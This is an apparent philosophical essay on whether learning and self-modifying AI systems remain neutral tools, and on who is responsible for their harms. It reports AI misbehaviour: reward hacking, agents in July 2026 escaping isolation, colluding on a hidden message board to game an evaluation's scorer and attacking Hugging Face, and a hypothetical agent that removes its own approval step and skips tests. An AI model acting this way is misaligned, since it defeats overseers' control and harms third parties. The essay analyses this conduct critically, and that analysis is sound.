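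In his paper on the checkers program, Samuel reports that it took 8 or 10 hours of machine time to learn to play better than he did. It started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of things that might matter in the game. The correct weights for these were "unknown and unspecified", including whether each should be positive or negative. Samuel supplied the method for finding the weights, but he cannot have supplied the weights themselves because he did not know them.

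I don't think Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" can fully cover this gap. It is harmless for the checkers program, because Samuel wanted the program to win and would presumably have approved of any weights that helped. The customer service agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds is different. Its policy also followed from an objective people had set and rules they had written, so by Samuel's definition the refunds were a subsidiary intention of the designers. But no designer wanted them, and a consequence of what someone intended is not necessarily intended itself.

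Self-modification widens the gap between what descends from the firm's choices and what the firm would approve. Suppose an agent makes a series of edits to its own code, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being one the firm would accept on reading it. The chance that the firm would accept all of them is about 37 per cent after 100 edits and about 5 per cent after 300, although the whole program still descends from the firm's choices.

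Turing saw a related puzzle in machines that learn. A machine's rules should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so it is hard to see how they could change. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. The origin defence is strongest here. The designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine set the benchmark and the rules for the archive, which served as a constitution that the agents could not amend. But the designers did not thereby intend every change the agents made under those rules, just as the people who write a constitution do not intend every law a later legislature passes under it.

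Samuel's choice between magic and an illusory will leaves out a more ordinary possibility, that a program can acquire information from its surroundings. The checkers program got it from the games it played, and the customer service agent got it from customers' ratings. Someone can believe in human free will and still accept that the ratings led the agent to a policy its programmers never considered.

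### Can people stop the process?

The control defence does not depend on what the designers foresaw. If a firm can see that its agent is giving money away and can switch it off, the agent is still a tool in one important sense, however strange its code has become.

Wiener granted that people might in principle be able to understand any machine they made, but they might not understand it until long after it had finished its task, when criticism would come too late to matter. He compared this to ataxia, in which patients may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they do not sense the position of their own bodies. An operator may likewise have a working off switch but not know that it is time to use it.

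This problem is more serious the faster a system edits itself, and designers partly decide that speed. If an agent edits itself once a minute and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each edit, then after an eight-hour day the reviewer has read 48 edits and 432 are waiting. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced only about six new agents a day, so a programmer could have read every change before the next cycle began. Wiener's argument is therefore a good reason to slow some machines down, but a weaker reason to think that nobody can control them.

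Wiener had another argument, which is harder to answer with better engineering. A slave owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener held that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Samuel would reply that a slave has a will of his own and a machine has none. The theory of goal preservation weakens that reply, because its realistic agent has a reason to resist correction even without a will in Samuel's sense. There is little evidence, though, that existing systems work like that.

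### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a prominent recent version of the control defence in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant. They argue against both utopian and dystopian pictures of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Their thesis is a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it.

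They hold that AI is a tool and that people can control it without technical breakthroughs. If so, a company could manage its agents much as it manages other hazardous equipment, by restricting what they can reach, inspecting them and keeping a means of stopping them. In the permission experiments, a small example of this approach, full testing before use kept every program correct.

The thesis's description, prediction and prescription need separate support. The description could have been accurate when the essay appeared in April 2025, and the prediction could still fail. The prescription might be sensible even if the description were wrong, because a company that has to treat its system as a tool cannot easily excuse itself by claiming that the system acted on its own. That would support the policy without settling whether the system behaves like a tool.

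Narayanan and Kapoor's later writing develops the idea that change will be gradual. In May 2025, they argued that artificial general intelligence is not a milestone, because no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. They announced a companion guide to *AI as Normal Technology* in a note added to the essay in September 2025, and they are expanding the essay's ideas into a book.

Gradual change would help the control defence by giving people time to notice mistakes. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic's reply, accepts that impacts may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. It calls the picture of AI as a tool that can be controlled without breakthroughs "deeply wrong," but accepts that some of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend may be right, for nearly opposite reasons.

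Wiener's article brings out another difficulty. How slowly a technology spreads through an economy has little to do with how quickly a single system using it can do damage, which may take only a weekend. Electricity took decades to spread, but a short circuit can still burn a house down in an hour. Slow diffusion gives legislators time to write rules, but it does not help the person responsible for watching one particular agent, who has to rely on the restrictions and the monitoring.

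### Is misbehaviour a malfunction?

Samuel mentioned malfunction only as a rare exception, but much of the defence of learning systems as tools now depends on it. When a lift stops between floors, people still consider it a tool and call a mechanic.

This defence relies on a distinction Turing had already drawn between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion. An *error of functioning* is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from how its designers built it to behave, such as a failed memory chip that garbles a weather forecast. An *error of conclusion* is a false output from a machine that is working properly, such as a forecast of sun on a day when it rains. Turing added that we must expect any method that learns from experience to make some errors of conclusion.

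Most of the failures in the experiments happened without a malfunction. The agent that removed the markers ran without a fault, and so did the permission programs that became unsafe. No component had broken even when the language model invented test results.

A defender can widen the term "malfunction" to mean any failure to serve the purpose that people had in mind, which includes reward hacking. Engineers call a car defective if its design makes it roll over on bends, even when every part matches the drawings. This argument is partly right. People can call the refunds a failure only because they defeated the firm's purpose, so people still judge the system by human purposes.

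The designer's intention may set the standard for what counts as a malfunction, but the dependence claim is about what determines the system's behaviour. If every departure from that intention counts as a malfunction, the claim is only that the system does what its designer intends except when it doesn't, which no experiment could disprove. The defence has content only if malfunctions are rare and unrelated to the system's normal operation, as Samuel assumed. Lifts do not get stuck more often as their motors improve, but a search that selects for high scores can find faults in a test *because* it is working well, and a stronger search tends to find more of them.

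### The incidents of July 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 were a harder test of these defences because they involved real companies and far more capable systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models got past the controls isolating them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this activity. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says that the agents escaped OpenAI's control.

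Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the evaluation. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

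The investigators read the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, and found that the most common motive was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it or tamper with it. *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, an early article in The Decoder, had said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Some were after solutions or login details. They only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what causes a model's behaviour, but about 1,300 transcripts are much better evidence than outsiders usually get.

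One can describe all this as misconfigured equipment. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards, on shared infrastructure with security holes, behind a barrier that failed. The agent that started the message board had concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately. Engineers who test a boiler without its safety valve should not be surprised when it bursts, and the remedy is a stronger test chamber.

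One can also describe the agents' conduct as unintended. OpenAI itself calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks." No one asked the agents to cooperate or to attack another company. The situation also did not dictate a single response. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, picked out a passage about an agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

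Both descriptions are accurate, and each leaves something out. The attack on Hugging Face would not have happened if the barrier had worked, or if the programs behind it had attempted their tasks and stopped. A boiler bursts where its wall is weakest, but it does not look for the weak place or pass the location on to other boilers. It is hard to judge from outside how much of the failure was due to the safeguards, because the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. One LessWrong commenter criticised the company for the restrictive terms.

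This case badly weakens the origin defence. Samuel could call the agents' interest in the scorer a subsidiary intention, since the evaluation rewarded a high score. But part of their reasoning rested on a false belief that nobody at OpenAI had given them. They had read a paper about the benchmark and wrongly concluded that the scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated, so they put great effort into making their cheating look legitimate. This was an error of conclusion, of the kind Turing told people to expect.

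The timing of the incident matters most for the control defence. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. For about a week OpenAI could have stopped the agents but did not know that it needed to, which is very nearly Wiener's ataxia. Greenblatt adds that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The control claim was true in the sense that people could stop these agents, but that did not help Hugging Face during that week.

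Anthropic's case is less clear. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports the company's disclosure that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, going back to April. The equipment reading is more natural here. If a model mistook a real company's systems for a practice target, it resembles a demolition crew sent to the wrong address, and the fault lies with whoever gave the address. If the model had good evidence that the target was real and carried on regardless, the comparison fails, because a decent crew would stop on finding people in the building. Either way, nobody at Anthropic intended the breaches, so the dependence claim fails for the outcome. The model's own conduct explains much of the failure only in the second case.

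These incidents may be more frequent than the malfunctions Samuel had in mind. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Without the total number of runs, this count doesn't show how common such failures are, and dozens in many millions of runs would still be rare. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst of them, asking what "motives" were at work and how training produced them. An instrumentalist can welcome this, since accident investigators also log and study aircraft failures, though they don't usually have to consider an aircraft's motives.

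### Did the agents modify themselves?

Self-modification seems to have played no part in the July attack. Greenblatt's summary describes no agent that changed its own weights or rewrote its harness. The message board comes closest, because agents could use it to learn what others had discovered, and one agent handed its work to another with the same task and a larger budget. The board let discoveries outlast the agent that made them, though calling it a shared memory would stretch the term. If training had taught the models to use such boards, that would not be self-modification either, since OpenAI ran the training. Nothing in the reports of Anthropic's disclosure points to self-modification.

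The incidents are therefore evidence about optimisation pressure. Capable systems searched so hard for a score that they ended up somewhere nobody had sent them, and this can happen with a system that never alters its own code. The incidents do not show that self-modification makes such conduct more likely, but it could make repair harder. After July, OpenAI had to fix its barriers and decide what to do about its models. If the agents had also been able to write what they learned about the scorer into their own standing instructions, someone would have had to find and remove those notes before the next evaluation.

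## Who is responsible for what a self-modifying system does?

The instrumental view also implies that any harm a tool does is the fault of the people who designed, made or used it. A bank clerk who says "the computer made a mistake" is making a poor excuse, because people wrote the program and chose to rely on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says roughly that people are morally responsible when their voluntary actions have morally significant outcomes that make praise or blame appropriate.

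This rule is hard to apply to programs that change themselves, because they can do harm that nobody wanted. Some people conclude that such a program is no longer a tool, while others point to the person who built it and say it must still be one. Both views assume that a program is neutral if and only if a person is responsible for what it does.

### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the traditional condition that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among suitable alternatives. With most machines, the operating manual ensures that somebody meets this condition. It describes to the operator what the machine will do in normal use, and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. The manual can be implicit, as with candles. Someone who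 burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. People would call this an accident, and society would bear the cost.

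He then gives the vehicle the ability to learn. It photographs the terrain, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. If it falls into a hole now, the technician can say she gave no such command. The programmer can say the method was sound and the decision depended on pictures the vehicle took after it had landed. Matthias tells a similar story about lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. One of them leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

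Matthias describes a gradual loss of control as programming methods have changed. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect and correct each one. If her program draws conclusions from a list of rules, she may not know the order in which it will apply them, but she can still read them. She can't read a neural network that way, so she has to test it. If the network keeps learning in use, even her tests go out of date, and mistakes become a normal part of its operation because it learns by trial and error. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program, and she has created "a machine that programs itself." When software acts far from its programmer, she also may not hear about a fault until much later.

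The bug-fixing agent belongs at the end of this sequence. Its manual would describe the version the firm installed, which no longer exists after several hundred edits. On Matthias's account, the manual could then no longer transfer control to the operator, and the manufacturer would not have control either. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot close.

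### How wide is the gap?

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. A court can order a company to compensate someone without deciding that anyone deserves blame. If the only problem is that the executive lost money, insurance could cover the loss.

Matthias also sets a very demanding standard for what a company must know to be held responsible. The lift company could not predict that half-hour wait, but it knew that a lift that learns by trial and error would sometimes leave somebody waiting. He says this kind of knowledge does not help to assign responsibility, because a statistic, such as 97 per cent of lifts running within 1 per cent of their best performance, does not rule out errors. That seems wrong. A drug company may know roughly how many patients will react badly without knowing which ones,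 and people hold it responsible for deciding to sell the drug despite that risk and for warning doctors.

Matthias accepts in a footnote that the lift company might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this a different point, but it may be the main one for self-modifying systems. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* replies to him that if a responsibility gap ever opens, it will be because people decided to deploy technologies without knowing how they would behave, not because the technology is complex.

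This reply does not cover every case. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. If they chose the balance carefully and everyone knew the limitations, a patient who gets a false alarm is harmed even though nobody did anything wrong. So there probably is a gap in responsibility, but it covers the harm that remains after people have taken reasonable care, and people already live with many accidents of that kind.

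### Tools, culprits or partners

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman (2024) sorts philosophers into those who doubt that the responsibility gap exists, those who accept it without much concern, and those who are concerned about it. The last group includes pessimists, who doubt that anyone can fill the gap. Most attempts to address it keep a revised instrumental view, hold machines answerable, or divide responsibility between people and machines.

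The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defends the revised instrumental view. She argues that people determine a robot's goals and behaviour directly, or indirectly by specifying its intelligence, or more indirectly by specifying how it acquires that intelligence. The last case extends the instrumental view to learning systems. The view also lets courts keep using familiar categories, such as design defects and professional malpractice. Critics worry that developers would become too cautious if they had to answer for everything a machine learned. But drug companies and aircraft makers already work under rules that make them cautious, and the public generally accepts that caution.

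The law already treats companies as persons without assuming that they are conscious, so holding machines answerable is less strange than it may sound. In February 2016 the American road safety agency told Google that it would interpret "driver" in its rules to mean the self-driving system, since no occupant of the planned car would be able to drive it. That interpretation settled what counted as the driver under the rules, but not who should pay after a crash. Fines can influence a company because it has money and its managers don't want to lose it. If a court fined a program, its owner would pay. If engineers lowered the program's score instead, the penalty would become another objective that the program might satisfy in an unintended way. A self-modifying program might also have overwritten the version that did the harm before anyone could penalise it.

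Moral responsibility is harder to extend to machines than legal personhood. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) asks whether people could hold machines responsible in the way they already hold companies responsible. He sees design as the main obstacle, because it works like covert manipulation and so excuses the machine. He also considers whether a very abstract design might leave the machine enough freedom to be responsible. An agent that had rewritten most of its own code would be a natural candidate for such freedom. Other philosophers think people could design a responsible agent, but that the difficulty would depend on which theory of responsibility is right.

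The remaining approach spreads responsibility over a network. Allan Hanson calls people and their machines "extended agencies", and Deborah Johnson says that the intentions of the designer, the system and the user are all at work when a computer does something. This approach fits how such systems are built. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, depended on two companies' models and on tests that came from volunteers. But describing the network doesn't settle who answers for what, which makes it easy to pass the blame, as when subordinates say they followed orders and superiors say a few subordinates went wrong on their own.

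### An agent as a table

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf asked whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for what it does. They were replying to Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who had argued in 2004 that computers are moral agents or may soon be.

Floridi and Sanders rely on *levels of abstraction*, which are choices of which features of a thing to observe. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, summarises the three features they look for. An agent is interactive if it affects its surroundings and they affect it, autonomous if it can operate without outside influence, and adaptable if it learns from earlier interactions. If observers ignore what a thing is made of and who made it, they can find all three features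 in people and in some programs. Floridi and Sanders do not require an agent to have free will, mental states or even responsibility.

Grodzinsky and colleagues use the same method to separate the user's view from the designer's. They model the agent as something controlled by a table. A telephone assistant for complaints might have this one:

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| First call from a customer | Apologise |
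| Second call from the same customer | Offer a voucher |
| Third call from the same customer | Fetch a manager |

A customer who calls three times may think that the assistant has learned to take her seriously, because she sees only her own words and its responses, and the responses have changed. The designer can see that all three rows were in the table before the first call and that the table has not changed. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that an agent with an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent, and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour.

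An agent that can change its table is a harder case. Suppose the assistant is allowed to edit the action column, and starts offering vouchers on the first call because this improves its ratings. If its table is fully modifiable, it can change every entry, including any that govern how it makes edits. Grodzinsky and colleagues suppose that such an agent could have what they write as "learning*" and "intentionality*", and could meet the conditions that Floridi and Sanders set. They still hold that the designer retains strong moral responsibility.

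We can reconstruct the reasoning from the two views. Users can't see the designer's decisions, but those decisions still shape what the agent does, even when it is described at a level of abstraction that leaves them out. Similarly, drivers can still be responsible for a crash when a report of it mentions only the cars. Letting the agent change every entry in its table is also a design decision, and a riskier one than fixing the table. Because the designer made the agent free to change, she cannot use that freedom as an excuse for what it does.

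This is a good argument about responsibility, but a less effective reply to Floridi and Sanders. They had distinguished being a moral agent from being responsible, so they could accept that the designer is responsible for everything the program does and still call the program a moral agent.

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from people on Twitter, and shut it down within 24 hours because its tweets included racist, sexist and antisemitic language. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users. The same three researchers, Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky, later applied their view to this case in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017). They argue that developers bear an additional burden of care when software that changes its own program deals directly with the public. Although nobody at Microsoft could have predicted a particular tweet, a company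 that lets strangers teach its program can predict that some of them will teach it insults.

### Several revisions later

Suppose a software house sells the bug-fixing agent to a hospital, with write access to its own harness. At first the agent runs every test on a repair and then asks an engineer to approve it. To save time, its first revision submits small repairs in groups of ten. The engineer always approves groups that only change the layout of a screen, so in its second revision the agent stops asking about those. Its third revision drops the slowest tests for any repair that needs no approval. Its fourth adds a tool that classifies repairs as layout or not. The tool later misclassifies a repair, and the hospital's system deletes 200 appointments. The agent wrote both the tool and the repair, so none of the code that failed came from the software house.

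The designer's responsibility depends on whether she could have foreseen and prevented this kind of outcome. The number of revisions does not by itself reduce her responsibility. Each edit saved a little time, so a designer who rewards speed and lets the agent edit its approval rule should expect the agent to weaken the rule gradually. She could have prevented this by storing the rule where the agent had no write access.

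More revisions can make trouble easier to foresee. If each edit has a 1 per cent chance of being unacceptable, as in the earlier calculation, the designer can be about 95 per cent sure that at least one of 300 edits will be bad, though she cannot know which. Matthias is right that she becomes less able to predict the agent's particular actions as it changes, but she also becomes more certain that something will go wrong.

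Other people's decisions can reduce the designer's share of responsibility much more than distance from the original code does. If the software house had delivered the agent without write access and the hospital switched it on against instructions, most of the blame would move to the hospital, though not necessarily all of it. Responsibility is not a fixed quantity, and two burglars who carry out a safe together can each be fully responsible for the theft. When no reasonable amount of care would have revealed the cause of a harm, the designer may owe the hospital an explanation and a repair without deserving blame. Grodzinsky and colleagues seem right to change their wording from "full" responsibility for the unmodifiable table to "strong" responsibility for the fully modifiable one.

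Popa reaches a similar conclusion by considering goals. She accepts that AI systems may set their own goals, but argues that these are sub-goals of ones that people have set. Even if artificial organisms could reproduce, the researchers' project would explain why they did. The researchers might, for example, have found breeding cheaper than building every generation from scratch.

The hospital's agent fits Popa's description, because grouping repairs served the goal of speed. But a sub-goal can defeat the goal it came from, as skipping the tests did. Her argument is therefore a good reason to question the designers after an accident, but a much weaker reason to think the system did what they wanted. She doesn't claim otherwise. She thinks such systems have agency, though not moral agency, and that studying them is more complicated than viewing them "simply as tools".

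### Responsible for an instrument that acts

In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) accepts that robots are agents but still thinks that their users are responsible for them as instruments. To be an agent in his sense, a system needs only states that represent its surroundings, states that specify how those surroundings should be, and the ability to act when the two differ. The Go program AlphaGo Zero probably qualifies, because it represents the board, aims at a win and chooses moves accordingly. Such a system is only a *minimal* agent, like an animal or a young child, because it lacks the capacities that responsibility requires.

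On his account, the problem is that the machine cannot be responsible because it is only a minimal agent. Its user seems not to be responsible either, because the machine's own agency comes between her and the outcome and takes away her control over it or her ability to foresee it.

Köhler replies that people already use minimal agents as instruments and already know who is responsible for them. A farmer does not choose each turn her sheepdog takes, and often could not predict it. If she sends the dog out beside a busy road and it drives the flock into traffic, people would still hold her responsible. Köhler prefers this model to Sven Nyholm's, in which people and machines act together as partners, because he expects current machines to lack the capacities that real collaboration needs.

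His conclusion applies only to *supervised* agents, which pursue a goal while some authority can stop them or take control. Saying that a self-modifying agent is supervised comes very close to making the control claim. During the week in July 2026 when OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, somebody had the power to stop them, but nobody was supervising them in any useful sense. The comparison with the farmer still helps, because if her dog roams for a week without her noticing, people will ask why she wasn't watching it. But they would be blaming her for poor supervision rather than for how she used the dog.

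### Is the gap in the technology or in the concept?

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think that this debate repeats an older one. Before 1962, most philosophers assumed that it is right to *hold* a person responsible because she already *is* responsible, by having capacities such as control and knowledge. Peter Strawson then reversed the order. On his view, practices such as resentment and gratitude come first, and to be responsible is to be a fitting target for them.

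The order affects whether a gap can appear. If control is what makes people responsible, then nobody is responsible for what a machine does when nobody controls it. If the practices come first, the software house may be responsible because people resent it for the lost appointments, provided that the resentment is fitting. Oimann and Tollon examined seven authors, some of whom believed in the gap and some of whom did not. None of those who believed in it put the practices first. Oimann and Tollon take no position on whether gaps exist, but conclude that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility and not in any advanced technology.

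Oimann and Tollon are probably right that many of the disputants talk past each other, but their conclusion gives too little weight to the technology. Whether resentment is fitting depends partly on what the software house could have known, and a system that rewrites its tests unobserved affects that, whichever theory is correct. Our practices of holding others responsible can also go wrong. Oimann and Tollon mention research showing that people tend to attribute moral responsibility to nonhuman agents, and a company might encourage this to avoid blame.

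### What the law asks

Courts must decide cases while philosophers still disagree, and they do not always need to find a guilty mind. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been just a report of someone's mental state. In contract, tort, corporate and criminal law, courts infer intent, impute it and sometimes rely on a fiction, because they use intent to allocate blame and manage risk. If so, a court could attribute an intention to a company even though no employee ever had it. Such a judgment might be good policy, but it would not be evidence for the dependence claim.

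Product liability mostly does not depend on intent. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and requires an injured person to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software, including updates, within the manufacturer's control.

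Matthias imagined a lift company that denied responsibility because its lift had changed itself after delivery. Under these rules, that statement might help the claimant, because it describes a feature the court has to examine. The directive still leaves gaps. It compensates individuals for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, so the executive would probably get nothing for his missed meeting. Lawyers will probably also argue about what counts as the manufacturer's control when an agent edits itself on a customer's computers.

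### A responsible designer does not make a neutral tool

A designer can be fully responsible even if the value, dependence and control claims are all false. If Winner is right about the Long Island bridges, Moses is to blame for them *because* they embody his ranking of drivers over bus passengers. A careless designer is responsible for harm she did not intend, because she should have foreseen and prevented it. And if someone knowingly releases a program that nobody can stop, her loss of control makes her more culpable, just as a driver cannot excuse a crash by saying he was too drunk to steer. Bryson may therefore be right that people are always answerable for their machines, but it doesn't follow that the machines are neutral.

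A responsibility gap is also not evidence that a machine has stopped being a tool. Matthias's first Mars vehicle did not learn or rank goals, and it did what the technician told it as soon as the signal arrived. It was about as neutral as a machine can be, yet nobody was responsible for its loss. A court could order the software house to pay for the harm its agent caused at the hospital without asking whether the agent had come to rank speed above safety. Finding that out would require testing how the agent behaves on other jobs.

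## Does the substantive view explain these systems better?

People can reject the instrumental view without adopting the substantive view. The instrumental view holds both that technology is neutral and that people control its development, so it fails if either part is false. Feenberg's table contains three alternatives to it. Only one of them is the substantive view, which Ellul held, and the evidence about self-modifying systems doesn't fit that view well either. Some artefacts have a ranking of outcomes built into them, and a search for high scores often produces behaviour that nobody intended, but in most of the experiments people could find the fault and remove it. Ellul made the far stronger claim that technical progress as a whole imposes efficiency on everyone and that nobody can steer it.

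### Where optimisation resembles Ellul's technique

The case against calling learning systems neutral tools rests mainly on optimisation. A system that searches hard for a high score on an incomplete objective tends to sacrifice whatever the objective omits, and a system that modifies itself can carry the result into later tasks. This sounds like Ellul's idea of technique. *Totalitarian Technics* (2025), a paper about software that writes up medical consultations, sums up that idea as "a self-perpetuating system of means detached from ends". The Darwin Gödel Machine worked in much this way, with agents editing agents and nobody deliberating about any single edit.

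If efficiency means getting the same result with fewer resources, though, the search did not select for it, since the better agents generally cost more to run. Ellul could reply that efficiency means doing best on whatever people measure. But then it is only a formal value, like money, and no longer supports the claim that technology imposes one particular way of living. The same loop might have produced slow, cautious agents if the researchers had scored caution.

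Instrumental convergence gives the resemblance better support. If systems with very different goals have reason to seek similar means, such as staying switched on, people could choose any objective and still get much the same behaviour. Feenberg thinks something like this happened to Japan and the Soviet Union when they imported Western machinery for their own purposes. For AI systems, however, the thesis depends on conditions that designers can change, for instance by giving a system a short task. There is also little direct evidence that current systems protect their goals.

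The optimisation argument is also easier to test than Ellul's theory, because researchers can run the same search twice with one rule changed. Zhang and colleagues did this when they compared stored scores with fresh ones, and refreshing the scores removed most of the failures. Ellul's theory can't be tested this way, since nobody can rerun the twentieth century without the assembly line. Experiments could also prove the optimisation argument wrong by showing that harder search usually leaves the omitted values intact. However, the argument covers less than Ellul's theory, because an experiment on one agent's score cannot show whether a whole industry is able to slow down.

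### Is optimisation a theory of value?

Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, revives part of the substantive view by criticising optimisation itself rather than any particular objective. On her account, the method came to AI from control theory, a branch of engineering that deals with problems such as guiding missiles and allocating resources. She argues that developers who apply it to human values also adopt the assumption that values are quantities one can infer from behaviour, measure and then increase, so the method is not "a neutral mathematical tool". She thinks many traditions, including Confucian ethics, would not recognise this account of values.

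She draws her examples from anthropology. Clifford Geertz watched men in Bali bet a large part of a year's income, at even odds, on a visibly outmatched fighting cock. They were standing by their allies and saving face, but a system that inferred their values from the bets might conclude that they were bad at gambling. Marcel Mauss noticed that reciprocating a gift at once turns it into a transaction, so the delay is part of what the gift means. Both cases are good evidence that behaviour is a poor guide to values when one doesn't know the setting.

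Schmer-Galunder argues that even a value that people could define precisely may be a bad target. One of her reasons is Goodhart's law. Another is that many values, such as courage, have a right amount, so a system that always seeks more will overshoot. She adds that a society that optimises for one idea of a good life settles what matters while people are still working it out. She grants that optimisation works well for planning routes or allocating resources, where people agree on what "better" means.

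The point about the right amount is the easiest to answer. A thermostat can maximise −(t − 20)², where t is the temperature. This score is highest at 20 degrees and falls on either side, so maximising it does not mean making the temperature as high as possible. But somebody still has to know the right amount to specify the score, and for courage that amount changes with every situation.

Her main historical case, taken from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, also supports a narrower conclusion than hers. German foresters in the eighteenth century planted timber trees at regular intervals and cleared away the undergrowth. Timber production rose, and the method became the world standard for a century, but the soil deteriorated and the replanted forests suffered more from disease and storms. The foresters failed by their own standard, because a dying forest yields little timber. An objective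 that covered a longer period, or included the condition of the soil, would have favoured a different forest. The case shows that their measure left something out, but not that every possible measure would have failed.

### Constraints, several values and uncertainty

A designer has alternatives to maximizing a single quantity. The bug-fixing agent that divides ten hours between repairs (a) and checking (b) illustrates some of them. As before, the true value to the firm is ln a + ln b.

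| What the agent maximises | Hours (a, b) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| ln a | Approaches (10, 0) | Falls without limit |
| ln a, with at least two hours of checking | (8, 2) | 2.77 |
| ln a + 0.1 ln b | (9.09, 0.91) | 2.11 |
| ln a + ln b | (5, 5) | 3.22 |

The constraint in the second row requires the agent not to neglect checking, but doesn't set how many repairs an hour of checking is worth. This limits the damage, although the agent then does exactly two hours of checking and has a reason to count trivial tests towards them. The agent in the third row assigns only a 10 per cent chance that checking matters, but still spends almost an hour on it because neglecting it completely would be so bad if it does matter. Both methods work only if somebody has already thought of checking.

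Combining several values is harder. Feenberg calls the saying "You cannot optimize two variables" the fundamental law of the instrumental view. The usual workaround is a weighted sum, as in the last row, where an equal proportional gain in either activity counts the same. But the weights set an exchange rate between the values, and Schmer-Galunder, following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, holds that some goods cannot be put on the same scale without distortion. A friend, for example, cannot be replaced by another person who performs the same social function.

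A designer could avoid setting an exchange rate between values by discarding an option only when another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. This rule eliminates fewer options as the number of values grows. If 50 options have unrelated scores on two values, four or five remain on average. With ten values, more than 47 remain, and a person has to choose among them.

The demand for a single number therefore comes largely from wanting a system to run unattended. A committee can argue about 47 options, but a search that produces a new agent every four hours needs a rule. Optimisation is neutral between objectives in the sense that a designer can choose almost any consistent ranking of outcomes, but it isn't neutral about whether to rank them at all. Schmer-Galunder is right that this is a commitment about values, but it is a thinner one than the efficiency and power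 that the substantive view attributes to technology, and people can avoid it by making the decision themselves.

In her best example, a friendship that someone pursues for its usefulness is no longer a friendship, and no technical fix, such as adding a constraint to the calculation, would change that. This is a reason for people not to optimise their friendships, but a city can still optimise the buses that friends take to visit each other. It is harder to say in general which activities should not be optimised. A hospital's appointment system, for example, may look like logistics to the scheduler but is part of the patient's care. Feenberg criticised earlier attempts to keep technology out of family life or religion because people rarely agree on which activities to protect, and because critics who take this approach stop asking how to improve technology in the areas where they accept it.

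### Competition and pauses in 2026

The substantive view also claims that humans do not choose how technology develops. The conduct of two AI companies in 2026 gives evidence both for and against this claim.

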